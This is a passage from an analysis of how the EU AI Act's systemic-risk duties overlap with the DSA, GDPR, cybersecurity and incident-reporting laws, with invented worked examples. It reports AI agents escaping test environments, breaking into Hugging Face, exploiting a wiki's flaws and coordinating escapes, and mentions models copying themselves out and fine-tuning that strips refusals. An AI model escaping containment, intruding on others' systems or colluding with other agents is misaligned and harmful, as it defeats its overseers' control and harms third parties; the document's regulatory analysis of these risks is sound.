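| Harm to minors, mental health and other fundamental rights | Yes | The provider must consider it, but keeps it only if it meets the definition |
| Manipulation | Yes, especially of elections and public debate | Always, if the harm could be large-scale |
| Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons | Partly, where use of the service threatens public security or health | Always |
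| Loss of control over a model | Hardly | Always |
| Theft of a model | No | Yes, through the Code's security rules |

The Grok images would probably fall outside a strict reading of the Code, because much simpler models can also undress people in photographs. The DSA does not exclude risks on that ground.

Manipulation is the clearest overlap, though the two assessments would still need different figures. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 million people in a country use the chatbot before an election. One in ten asks it about politics, 30% of those are undecided, and talking to the chatbot changes how 2% of the undecided people vote:

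20,000,000 × 0.10 × 0.30 × 0.02 = 12,000 votes

The company needs all four numbers for the DSA assessment and should also consider whether the chatbot favours certain news sources. The 2% is still relevant under the Code, but the people at risk may never have opened the chatbot, because a campaign could run the model through its API and use it to write to voters on other platforms. The company could therefore run one persuasion experiment for both laws, but would have to estimate separately how many people each route reaches.

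### Can a platform assessment replace a model assessment?

Recital 118 of the AI Act appears to let some companies avoid a second assessment. Models embedded in designated platforms and search engines are already subject to the risk rules of the Digital Services Act (DSA), so the corresponding AI Act duties "should be presumed to be fulfilled" unless significant systemic risks that the DSA does not cover "emerge and are identified" in the models.

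However, the Court of Justice held in *Nilsson* (1998) that a preamble has no binding force and cannot justify departing from a law's provisions. Article 55 contains no exception for models inside platforms. Article 55(2) does contain a binding presumption for harmonised standards, so lawmakers could have written one for these models too. The recital is therefore safest to read as guidance on evidence. The AI Office could accept a good DSA analysis of election risks as part of a Model Report without treating the rest of the report as complete.

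Even if the presumption were binding, it would apply only "to the extent" that the model is embedded in the designated service. In the invented hospital example, if criminals used the chatbot to plan a ransomware attack, the company could perhaps cover this in its DSA assessment as a threat to public security. If they used the same model through its programming interface, or stole a copy, the DSA assessment would not cover the attack. It also would not normally cover agents that escape during tests before release, as happened in July 2026.

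The exception for uncovered risks is also partly circular. Somebody has to identify such a risk before the presumption falls away, but the DSA does not require the tests that would find it, such as checking whether a model deceives its testers. A company that skipped its model assessment because of the presumption would be less likely to find a reason why the presumption should not apply.

Grok's developer, for example, could have argued that the DSA already covered Grok inside X, while X left Grok out of its DSA assessment. Nobody would then have carried out the assessment that each law relied on. The problem could be worse if different companies owned the platform and the model, because the model's provider would depend on a customer that may know little about how the model works.

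The Commission does not seem to treat DSA designation as an exemption. It questioned OpenAI again about its model incidents more than two months after designating ChatGPT. This is weak evidence, because OpenAI's extra DSA duties had not yet started and the questions concerned loss of control, which falls within the recital's exception anyway.

### Personal data: one test, different questions

A data protection impact assessment under Article 35 of the GDPR must describe the processing, explain why it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to people's rights, and set out how the company will reduce those risks. The Code contains no general duty for a company to show that it needs the personal data it uses. The GDPR also protects each individual, so a harm can matter even if it is too small to affect the Union market.

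Suppose, again with invented figures, that testers make 10,000 attempts to extract personal details from a model's training data, and 20 (0.2%) succeed. At that rate, if 50,000 users a month each make one such attempt, about 100 will succeed. The company might reasonably conclude that this is not a systemic risk under the Code, but it would still have to deal with the leaks under the GDPR.

Such tests help show whether a model is anonymous under data protection law. According to Opinion 28/2024 of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting that data, or of obtaining it through ordinary questions, is insignificant. If the model isn't anonymous, the GDPR can apply to the model itself as well as to its training and use. The EDPB also expects companies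 that use someone else's model to make an appropriate check on whether its developer trained it lawfully. A company can therefore use the same extraction test in its data protection assessment, its Model Report and the evidence it gives customers.

Many developers rely on legitimate interests to justify collecting training data from the web. They have to show that their interest is legitimate, that they need the data, and that people's rights do not outweigh that interest. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) list ways to shift this balance in the developer's favour, such as not collecting certain categories of data. Filtering could also help with other risks. For example, excluding medical forums leaves the model with fewer private details to reveal.

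The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) state that if a company with a designated service identifies systemic risks under the DSA, a data protection impact assessment is "likely to be mandatory". According to Hunton's *EDPB Adopts Guidelines on the Interplay Between the DSA and the GDPR*, the company may add this assessment to its DSA assessment or combine the two where the risks involve personal data. The company still has to address necessity and individual rights, as the GDPR requires.

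### Fundamental rights: the user's own assessment

Article 27 of the AI Act requires certain organisations that use high-risk systems to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. They include public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to assess people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance.

Suppose a company uses the chatbot's underlying model to build a tool for screening benefit claims, and a city buys the tool. The city must describe how and how often it will use the tool, what harms the tool could cause and to whom, who will oversee it, and what will happen if something goes wrong. The city must then notify the national market surveillance authority of the results.

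The model's developer can't do this for the city. It may know that the model misunderstands 3% of claims written in poor German, but not how many of the city's claimants write poor German or whether an official reads each refusal. The city can still use the developer's test results. If it receives 10,000 such claims a year, it should expect about 300 misunderstandings and can decide how many staff it needs to catch them.

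Article 27 lets an organisation rely on an earlier assessment, or on one from the system's provider, if the case is similar. If a data protection impact assessment already meets some of the requirements, the fundamental rights assessment only has to complement it. The city would not have to describe its data processing twice, but would have to add risks that data protection doesn't cover, such as claimants losing money while they appeal.

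The EDPB and the Commission have been working on joint guidelines about the AI Act and the GDPR, planned for 2026. According to Roccia's *A view from Brussels*, these may let organisations put their fundamental rights and data protection assessments in one document. An EDPB legal officer told a conference that anyone who needs a fundamental rights assessment will most likely need a data protection assessment too, but that the reverse is not always true. A chatbot company may therefore have to assess data protection even though it has no duty to assess fundamental rights under Article 27.

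### Duplicates and second looks

Industry's main complaint is that overlapping laws make compliance unpredictable. DOT Europe, an association of internet companies, warned that the draft DSA and GDPR guidelines risked "creating more uncertainty than clarity". The final version followed a consultation that drew 33 contributions, more than half from companies and business associations. The EDPB (2026) reports that businesses concentrated on practical implementation, while non-governmental organisations wanted stricter protection of minors and tighter limits on profiling. Public authorities wanted legal certainty and no conflicting enforcement.

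The businesses have a good case where several authorities could punish the same conduct. The maximum fines are 3% of worldwide turnover under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, 4% under the GDPR and 6% under the DSA. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could in theory face fines totalling €2.6 billion. In *bpost* (2022), the Court of Justice allowed two proceedings over the same facts, but only if clear rules make this foreseeable, the authorities coordinate, and the combined penalties are proportionate. The EDPB wants the authorities to consult each other, partly for this reason.

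Duplication is also harmful when a company repeats work that can't change the result. If three teams run the same extraction test on the same model, or count the chatbot's users in three different ways, they gain nothing and are more likely to send regulators figures that don't match.

Supporters of stronger protection worry that simplification will remove safeguards along with the paperwork. According to the IDPC's *EDPB and EDPS support streamlining AI Act implementation* (2026), the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor backed the aims of the AI Omnibus but insisted that simpler administration must not weaken fundamental rights. Vergnolle asks whether the EU should enforce its existing rules before adding new ones, such as the ban on AI systems that create sexual images without consent. Her point is strong for X, which the DSA already covers, but weaker for a small "nudification"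 website that falls far below the DSA's threshold of 45 million users for very large platforms.

A second assessment is useful when it can change a decision. In the hospital scenario, a provider might want to keep every conversation for a year to search for signs of criminals writing intrusion tools. Its safety team would see more data as better monitoring, so a safety assessment alone could easily miss the option of deleting some conversations sooner. Data protection reviewers would ask whether the team needs ordinary people's conversations about their health or marriages to find those criminals. The provider might then keep flagged conversations for a year and delete the rest after 30 days, if its tests showed that this caught nearly as many attackers.

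The company could therefore keep one evidence file, with test results, user numbers and records of safeguard failures, and have different people draw the conclusions for each law. Regulators would have to agree on what they will accept. Because the Commission receives both the Model Report and the DSA assessment, it could start by publishing a list of evidence that companies may submit once for both. This would give recital 118 a practical use without changing the law.

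## Where do model duties overlap with cybersecurity and incident reporting rules?

"AI cyber risk" can mean that someone attacks an AI model, such as by copying it from its developer's servers, or that someone uses a model to attack others, such as by breaking into a hospital's network with a chatbot's help. EU cybersecurity law mostly requires organisations to protect their own systems and products, so a provider can reuse a cybersecurity assessment to show that its model is hard to steal. The same assessment reveals little about how much the model could help someone attack a hospital.

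### Stealing a model and attacking with it

Article 55(1)(d) of the AI Act requires a provider to ensure adequate cybersecurity for a model with systemic risk and for the physical infrastructure it runs on.

Under Commitment 6 of the Code, a signatory must set a Security Goal, which specifies the attackers its defences should stop. According to the Code's text on the Future of Life Institute's website, these must include outside groups comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. They must also include insiders, among whom the Code counts an AI model that tries to copy itself out of the company. The signatory must add government hackers if it expects them to attack.

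The Code lists security measures that a signatory must either adopt or replace with equivalents. They include keeping a register of every device that stores an unreleased model's parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), checking at least every six months who has access to the parameters, and running models in isolated environments (sandboxes). In its first information requests, in August 2026, the AI Office asked how providers protect their models against physical, human and AI-related risks, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

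Attacks that use the model come under "cyber offence", one of the four risks that every signatory must assess. Murray and colleagues estimate this risk in their nine cyber models.

Measures against model theft often do nothing to prevent misuse by customers, and vice versa. Encrypting a model's parameters helps protect them from theft, but a customer can still ask the chatbot for malicious software. If the chatbot has been trained to refuse such requests, a thief can retrain a stolen copy to comply.

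A provider still has to consider the two risks together, because theft removes the safeguards that its estimate of cyber offence depends on. In the invented hospital example, safeguards with a 74% chance of holding kept expected harm just below a limit of €100 million a year. Suppose there is also a 10% chance that criminals have a stolen copy without safeguards throughout the year, which would raise harm to €156 million:

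0.9 × €99.8 million + 0.1 × €156 million ≈ €105 million

The model now exceeds the limit, although the chatbot's own safeguards are as good as before.

### What the cybersecurity laws cover

From 11 December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of hardware and software to assess a product's cybersecurity risks, taking into account its intended purpose, its reasonably foreseeable use and how long people will use it.

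The NIS2 Directive mainly covers medium-sized and large organisations in listed sectors, such as hospitals, energy companies, cloud providers and search engines. Article 21 requires them to manage risks to the networks and systems behind their services, in proportion to how likely and severe incidents would be. They must also consider each direct supplier's weaknesses. A hospital that uses an AI tool to sort emergency patients therefore has to consider what would happen if someone hacked the tool's supplier.

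Article 22 of NIS2 lets member states, the Commission and the EU's cybersecurity agency (ENISA) jointly assess the supply chain of a critical technology. If they chose AI models, hospitals could start from one shared assessment instead of each investigating the same few providers.

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial companies since January 2025. They must identify their risks from information and communication technology and check whether they depend too heavily on one supplier. If 40 banks use the same model to detect fraud, each may consider an outage manageable, but all 40 would lose their fraud checks at once. DORA therefore lets EU supervisors designate some suppliers as critical and oversee them directly. The first list, published in November 2025, named 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud, but no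 specialist AI developer.

| | Cyber Resilience Act | NIS2 | DORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must assess? | Manufacturers | Organisations in listed sectors | Financial companies |
| What must they assess? | Risks to the product's security | Risks to the systems behind their services, including from suppliers | ICT risks, including from suppliers |
| Is a downloadable model in scope? | Contested | Not by itself, but an organisation that uses it must manage the risk | Yes, as part of the bank's own systems once installed |
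| Is a model that customers reach through an API in scope? | Usually only as part of a product such as an app | Contested | Probably, as a service the bank buys |
| Is the cloud service that runs the model in scope? | Only if a product needs it to work | Yes | Yes, as a supplier |

Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a service is generally not a product if customers reach it only through an API, the interface other software uses to send requests to a model. A chatbot app for phones is a product, and the law also covers remote processing that the product needs in order to work and that the manufacturer is responsible for. The app's risk assessment could therefore include the model on the provider's servers, while the same model sold only through an API would probably not be covered.

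It is contested whether the Cyber Resilience Act covers downloadable models, because the Act defines software as computer code and a model consists mostly of numbers. A provider could argue that the file of numbers is data rather than software, but this argument is weak if the provider also supplies the code that runs the model, as most do. Either way, the Act exempts open-source software that nobody supplies commercially.

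Whether NIS2 covers a model provider depends partly on whether its API counts as a cloud service, which the directive defines as remote, on-demand access to a flexible pool of shared computing resources. An API that companies pay for by the amount they use seems to qualify, because the directive's recitals include software offered as an online service among the types of cloud computing. A provider could still argue that it sells answers rather than computing resources. OpenAI may be covered anyway, because NIS2 also applies to search engines and defines them almost exactly as the DSA does, and the Commission has already decided that ChatGPT meets the DSA's definition.

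The Cyber Resilience Act does include one duty towards outsiders, which requires products to minimise their negative effects on the availability of services that other devices or networks provide. This duty could cover an app that floods a network with traffic, but it is unlikely to cover a chatbot that explains how to break into a network.

A high-risk AI system that meets the essential requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement for such systems. No such rule exists for general-purpose models, so a provider can show the AI Office the same security audit, but the Office may find it insufficient under Article 55(1)(d).

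### Who must report what, and when

The overlap causes the most extra work in incident reporting. Article 55(1)(c) of the AI Act, quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay" but sets no number of days. The Code adds deadlines for its signatories. The table gives the rules in force in December 2026. Unless otherwise noted, the first deadline runs from when the organisation becomes aware of the incident.

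| Rule | Trigger | First deadline | Later reports | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55(1)(c) | Serious incident | Without undue delay | No fixed dates | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities |
| Code, Commitment 9 | The model directly or indirectly led to a serious incident | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Every four weeks until resolved; final report within 60 days of resolution | AI Office and, as applicable, national authorities |
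| NIS2, Article 23 | Severe disruption or financial loss, or considerable damage to others, including where the incident could have caused it | 24 hours | Fuller notification within 72 hours; final report a month after that | National incident response team or authority |
| Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14 (since 11 September 2026) | Attackers are exploiting a flaw in a product, or a severe incident affects its security | 24 hours | Fuller notification within 72 hours; final report 14 days after a fix is available for a flaw, or a month after the fuller notification for an incident | National incident response team and ENISA |
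| DORA, Article 19 | Major ICT incident | 4 hours after the company classifies it as major, and normally within 24 hours of becoming aware | Intermediate report within 72 hours of the first; final report a month after that | Financial supervisor |
| GDPR, Article 33 | Personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people's rights at risk | 72 hours | Further information in phases | Data protection authority; also the people affected if the risk is high |

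The Code's deadlines run from when the signatory learns that its model was involved. A hospital may know for weeks that it is under attack before anyone works out which model the attackers used.

Suppose a provider sells a chatbot app and runs its model as a cloud service. At 9:00 on a Wednesday, it discovers that attackers have used a flaw in the app to steal the model's parameters and thousands of private conversations. Assuming that all the relevant laws apply, it must send:

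- early warnings under NIS2 and the Cyber Resilience Act by 9:00 on Thursday;
- fuller notifications under both laws, and a data breach notification under the GDPR, by 9:00 on Saturday;
- an initial report under the Code by Monday.

That makes six reports in five days to at least three authorities. Banks that use the service may also need answers within hours to meet their own DORA deadlines.

The theft would clearly matter under NIS2, because a 2024 implementing regulation treats the theft of a cloud provider's trade secrets as a significant incident. It's less clear that the AI Act requires a report. As quoted by the law firm DLA Piper (2025), the Act defines a serious incident as an "incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of obligations that protect fundamental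 rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. DLA Piper adds that many of these terms are vague or undefined.

The definition fits models badly, since it refers to AI systems and doesn't mention theft. The Code largely solves this for signatories, because its five-day reporting deadline covers serious breaches such as cyberattacks and the theft of model parameters. But a provider that hasn't signed, such as Meta, could argue that it doesn't have to report a stolen model until somebody causes serious harm with it. The provider might still have to report the stolen conversations, because data protection is a fundamental right.

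The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on serious incidents covers only high-risk systems and expressly excludes Article 55(1)(c). It limits double reporting for those systems. According to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*, a financial company already subject to DORA would need to file an additional AI Act report only if the incident involved fundamental rights. Model providers have a reporting template from the Commission but no similar relief from double reporting.

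Other countries offer little experience to draw on. As of July 2025, only the EU and China had made incident reporting compulsory for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025).

### Which rules applied to the Hugging Face intrusion?

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face involved both kinds of cyber risk because OpenAI failed to contain agents it was testing, and the agents then broke into another company's systems.

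OpenAI and Anthropic both reported their incidents to the Commission before these became public, a Commission official said on 31 July, as quoted in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The AI Office later sent its formal requests because it judged the documents that the companies had voluntarily disclosed to be insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which recounts Euronews' reporting.

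Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers such incidents. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* that OpenAI's incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. In *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, Hennis (2026) is more doubtful that OpenAI was required to file a report it submitted.

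It is unclear whether the Act's exemption for testing before release applies, and whether the intrusion caused one of the listed harms. Nobody died, so the most likely are serious harm to property and a breach of data protection rules, and both depend on what the agents damaged or copied. OpenAI's position under the Code is clearer, because Commitment 9 applies throughout a model's life, including development, and its five-day category mentions cyberattacks. If the breach was serious, OpenAI had committed to report it whether or not the model was on the market.

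The Commission's statements to the press have concerned the AI Act. How the other laws applied is inference:

- Under NIS2, Hugging Face could count as a cloud provider because it hosts models and data for others. If the intrusion was significant, it would have had 24 hours to send an early warning. NIS2 is a directive, so this depends on national law, which several countries adopted late.
- Under the GDPR, Hugging Face would have had 72 hours to notify the authority if the agents reached personal data and this put people at risk. It would also have had to tell any business customers for whom it stored the data.
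- Under DORA, a bank would have had to report only if the intrusion caused a major incident in its own systems.
- Under the Cyber Resilience Act, nobody had to report, because the reporting duty began two months later.

If the same attack happened now, it would be unclear whether the Cyber Resilience Act required the manufacturer of the exploited software to report the flaw. Manufacturers must report a flaw once a "malicious actor" has exploited it without the system owner's permission, and a recital excludes flaws that people find through good-faith testing. OpenAI's staff were running a test, but Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in it. The manufacturer should probably report the flaw anyway, because criminals could soon use it too.

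### How incidents should change a risk model

Signatories to the Code must investigate the causes of serious incidents to inform their risk assessment, and must account for incidents in their estimates. They may also have to update their Model Report after a near miss, or after an incident involving another company's similar model. After July, other providers of comparable models may therefore have had to reconsider their estimates.

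An incident can change a frequency. Suppose a provider estimates that an agent leaves its test environment in one of every 10,000 test runs, and gives this estimate as much weight as 10,000 observed runs. In the next 10,000 runs, four agents escape:

(1 + 4) / (10,000 + 10,000) = 1 in 4,000

At 20,000 runs a year, the provider should now expect five escapes a year instead of two.

An incident can also show that an assumption was wrong. Suppose the four agents escaped together because one found a way out and told the others. If the provider counts this as a single event, its estimated frequency is still 1 in 10,000 (2 in 20,000). But it can no longer assume that agents escape one at a time, so it must raise its estimate of how much damage an escape could do. This matters for the Hugging Face intrusion, in which more than 700 agents took part, according to ECO.

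Incident counts depend on how an incident is defined. Between May and July 2026, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used a German wiki for software developers as their own notice board, and some tried to exploit flaws in the site. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026) reports that four researchers counted 14,666 edits to 4,584 pages by 3,103 agents. The Commission confirmed it had received an incident report from OpenAI. A risk modeller could record this as one incident, as 3,103 incidents (one per agent) or, if the wiki suffered no serious harm, as a near miss. The Code calls for data on near misses only where they appear to be connected to a serious incident, so some useful warnings may never reach the AI Office.

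The hospital example has the same problem. An attack that closes a hospital's emergency department for a week is almost certainly a significant incident under NIS2. But if no patients are seriously harmed and the hospital recovers, the disruption is arguably not irreversible, and the AI Act may not require a report. National authorities could learn of all 39 successful attacks a year and the AI Office of only a few. Under NIS2, hospitals must report the likely cause of an attack but don't have to say whether the attackers used AI, which they may not know. Neither set of reports would show whether the provider was right to estimate that AI was responsible for 19 of the attacks.

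Reports also need a denominator, such as the number of test runs. Suppose provider A reports 40 escapes in a million test runs and provider B reports ten in 50,000. A reports four times as many incidents, but B's agents escape five times as often per run. The Code doesn't require incident reports to include the number of runs. A low count may also mean that a provider isn't looking carefully. According to ECO, Virkkunen told journalists that companies are sometimes unaware of what their own agents are doing.

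Some of the missing data may already exist. Under NIS2, each member state sends ENISA anonymised summaries of significant incidents every three months. The AI Office could use them to check providers' assumptions about how often hospitals suffer attacks, even if the summaries don't show which attacks involved AI.

### One entry point, or 27

In November 2025, the Commission proposed a single EU entry point for incident reports as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package separate from the AI Omnibus. A company would report once, and the portal would pass the information to each authority that needed it. Taylor Wessing's *The digital omnibus and incident reporting* lists six laws that the portal would cover, and the AI Act is not one of them. The six are NIS2, the GDPR, DORA, the Cyber Resilience Act, the Critical Entities Resilience Directive and the eIDAS rules on electronic identity.

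The industry association DIGITALEUROPE, in *Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now* (2026), asked lawmakers to add it, arguing that simplification "cannot stop at the portal". That criticism is fair because, according to Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, ENISA would run the portal but organisations would keep the existing NIS2 triggers and deadlines. Under the proposal, the provider in the Wednesday example would fill in fewer forms, but the resulting data would not be much easier to combine.

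The Council of the EU, which represents member states' governments, agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. The position would replace the EU portal with an entry point in each country and add an EU-level information point, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. Negotiations can start only once the European Parliament has its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. The current reporting channels therefore remain in place.

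The Council would also relax the GDPR's rules. Companies would have to report only breaches likely to put people at high risk, and would have 96 hours to do so, according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026). The provider in the example would have until Sunday instead of Saturday. The higher threshold would spare companies and authorities many reports of minor breaches, but it would leave risk modellers with less evidence of how often chatbots leak personal data.

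Model providers will probably keep reporting separately to the AI Office. Their reports are mainly for an EU office, so sending them through a national portal would add an unnecessary step. Few people should also see a report that explains how agents got past a provider's safeguards. The EU could instead give each incident a reference number that companies would use under every law. The AI Office could then match a provider's report with a hospital's report on the same incident without sending either to every authority.

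## Which risks fall between the rules for models and the rules for systems?

The AI Act regulates general-purpose models in one chapter and high-risk systems in another. But the harm a model does depends on the software around it, who uses it and where. A model that answers questions about medicines is fairly harmless in a student's revision app, but more dangerous in a tool that decides which emergency patient sees a doctor first.

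Risk modellers generally prefer to assess the whole system. Jackson and colleagues write about AI systems rather than models because most risk modelling would have to include a model's tools, interfaces and supporting software. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) calls the Act's choice of the word "model" a liability, because systems and agents may replace models as significant sources of risk.

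The Code of Practice partly corrects this. Signatories should consider the system's design, its other software and the computing power available when the model runs, as far as they can reasonably foresee them. A provider can foresee that somebody will build a medical tool on its model, but hardly how one hospital will staff its emergency department at night.

### A triage tool and the model inside it

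Suppose a software company builds a triage tool on another company's general-purpose model with systemic risk and sells the tool to hospitals. A nurse enters a patient's symptoms, and the tool rates how urgently the patient needs a doctor. The AI Act lists emergency triage among its high-risk uses, and the tool will probably also count as a medical device.

| | Must assess | Can see | Usually can't see |
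|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The model's systemic risks (Article 55) | Training data, general test results, safeguards | Patients, nurses, the tool's mistakes |
| Tool company | Risks to health, safety and fundamental rights (Article 9, once it applies); clinical safety and performance (Medical Device Regulation) | Clinical tests, complaints from its own customers | The model's training data, failures in competitors' tools |
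| Hospital | Effects on fundamental rights, if it is a public hospital (Article 27, once it applies) | Its own patients and staff | Why the tool fails, whether other hospitals have the same problem |

Some failures are too spread out for any of the three to notice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an update to the model causes the tool to rate one seriously ill patient in every 2,000 emergency patients as able to wait. Nurses catch four out of five of these mistakes. A hospital with 100 emergency patients a day would then miss:

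100 × 1/2,000 × 1/5 = 0.01 patients a day

At a single hospital, one missed patient every 100 days looks like bad luck. But if eight companies have each sold a tool built on this model to 50 hospitals, the 400 hospitals together would miss four patients a day. If hospitals reported these cases, each company might eventually notice its own share, one patient every two days. The model provider deals with all eight companies but receives no patient records.

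It's also unclear whether the model provider would have to look for this problem. A systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, and the harm here comes from a weakness in the model, so the provider could leave it out of its assessment. But the risk arguably does depend on those capabilities, because hospitals would be unlikely to trust a less capable model with triage. The Code also requires signatories to consider risks to public health. Medical device authorities have a clearer duty to act, but they would see eight separate products with a few complaints each.

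### What the model provider passes on

Article 53(1)(b) requires a model provider to give documentation to downstream providers, the companies that build systems on its model. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), downstream providers need to understand the model well to integrate it and to meet their own duties under the Act.

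Annex XII of the Act sets the minimum content, which includes the model's intended tasks, its acceptable use policy, how it interacts with other software, the format and maximum size of its inputs, and some information about its training data. The annex doesn't list test results or the systemic risk assessment. The triage company could therefore learn that the model accepts 200 pages of text but not how often it misjudges chest pain. The company could argue that it needs such figures to understand the model's limitations, but the Act doesn't settle how much detail it can demand.

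REACH exposure scenarios are more useful to customers than acceptable use policies because they set out conditions for safe use. For the triage model, a scenario might require a nurse to confirm every rating, exclude children under two, and have the tool company repeat its clinical tests after each update. An acceptable use policy can forbid medical use, but it doesn't have to explain what would make that use safe.

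REACH also requires customers to tell their supplier if its safety advice doesn't work. Under the AI Act, the tool company will have to report serious incidents to national authorities, but not to the model provider. The Code requires signatories to tell customers how to report incidents, which helps only if customers choose to report them.

A model provider could group similar uses together, as chemical suppliers do, and start with the few uses where mistakes can kill. This would help answer the objection that a general-purpose model has thousands of uses while a solvent has a few dozen. The greater danger is that providers would ban medical use to avoid the work, and that some companies would ignore the ban.

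Article 25(4) will help once it applies. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of a component to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. The AI Omnibus postponed this article along with the other main duties on high-risk systems. For now, a small software company has to negotiate with a much larger supplier for test results.

### Capable models below the compute threshold

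A model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP can still have systemic risk. A provider that knows its model has high-impact capabilities must notify the Commission even if the model is below the threshold, and the Commission can also designate such a model on its own initiative. *Annex XIII* of the Act lists the criteria for designation, which include benchmark results and the model's autonomy, access to tools and number of users. The annex presumes a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. The law blog Technology's Legal Edge points out that the Commission has broad leeway to judge whether a model matches "the most advanced models".

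The legal gap is therefore small, but somebody still has to notice the model. Caputo expects the threshold to matter more in practice than a mere presumption should, because it gives officials a clear cut-off when they can't examine every model. The Commission's indicative figure for a general-purpose model is 10^23 FLOP of training compute. As of 2025, the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above that figure and another 126 that might exceed it, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. Most of them were probably below the 10^25 threshold.

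Reasoning models make the threshold less reliable because they gain ability by doing more computation for each answer. Recital 111 of the Act counts the computation used to improve a model before release, including fine-tuning and the production of artificial training data. A company must therefore count the computation used to train a model to reason, but not what the model uses afterwards, even if a customer lets it work on one problem for hours. Caputo wrote when many people expected progress from larger training runs to stall, but his point holds even without that forecast, because ability can come from both larger training runs and more computation per answer.

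The Commission's guidelines call training compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities, but defend using it because companies can estimate it fairly easily. They leave open the use of benchmarks later. Compute is a reasonable first filter, but it would be a poor reason to ignore risks from models below the threshold.

### Modified models

Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) explains that the Act doesn't address who is responsible for a model after another company modifies it. Under the Commission's guidelines, the modifier becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The main indicator is whether the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the modifier can't know or estimate the original figure, it can use a threshold of a third of 10^25 FLOP for models with systemic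 risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for others, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

Suppose the triage company fine-tunes a model with 100 billion parameters on a billion tokens (fragments of words) from medical records. A common approximation is six operations per parameter for each token:

6 × 10^11 × 10^9 = 6 × 10^20 FLOP

If the original training took 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the indicator is 10^25 FLOP, roughly 17,000 times what the company used. The company would therefore remain a system provider. This is sensible because Article 9 will require it to assess the tool anyway, and it couldn't assess the whole model.

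The compute indicator works less well when someone fine-tunes a downloadable model to stop it refusing dangerous requests. This can take very little computation yet greatly increase the risk of cyberattacks. The Commission could still treat that person as a provider because, according to CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, the core test is whether the change is significant, and the compute figure is only a rule of thumb. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that, under a Commission FAQ, it also matters who has operational control over the resulting system.

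Anyone who becomes the provider of a model with systemic risk by modifying an existing model must meet all the systemic-risk duties, as artificialintelligenceact.eu notes. But someone who posts an altered model anonymously is unlikely to send the AI Office a Model Report. Realistically, efforts to address this risk have to start with the original provider, so its risk model should include what others could do with a few days of fine-tuning.

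Responsibility for a model can also shift to another company when nobody changes the model. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that the original developer remains responsible for the model when another company builds it into a system, unless the developer has explicitly excluded distribution in the EU. A triage company that offered its system in the EU despite such an exclusion could then have to assess the systemic risks of a model it can't inspect.

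### Models that stay inside the company

The Act's exemption for research and testing before release matters less if the model later goes on sale, because Article 55 also covers risks from a model's development. Virkkunen has said that the rules cover a model's life cycle and that the EU has enough tools to deal with AI systems that escape control, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

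The rules are harder to apply to a model that is never sold. Suppose a company uses its best model for a year to write software and run experiments, but sells only a weaker one. The stronger model could escape its test environment, or criminals could steal it. The company could argue that it never placed that model on the market and so had no duty to assess it.

Recital 97 exempts a company's own model if the company uses it for purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A company that depends on its internal model to build the products it sells might not qualify. Recitals can't create duties, however, so the Commission would still have to show that the articles cover such a model.

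The Commission would also have to find out that the model exists. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* describes a whistleblower tool for reporting suspected breaches confidentially. The Commission is also considering embedded evaluators, who could find such models more systematically, but only at companies that let them in.

### Downloadable models and postponed duties

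Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties under certain conditions, unless the model has systemic risk. A triage company that builds on a smaller open model may therefore have no right to the information required by Article 53(1)(b). Arab48 notes that the duties on copyright and training-data summaries still apply.

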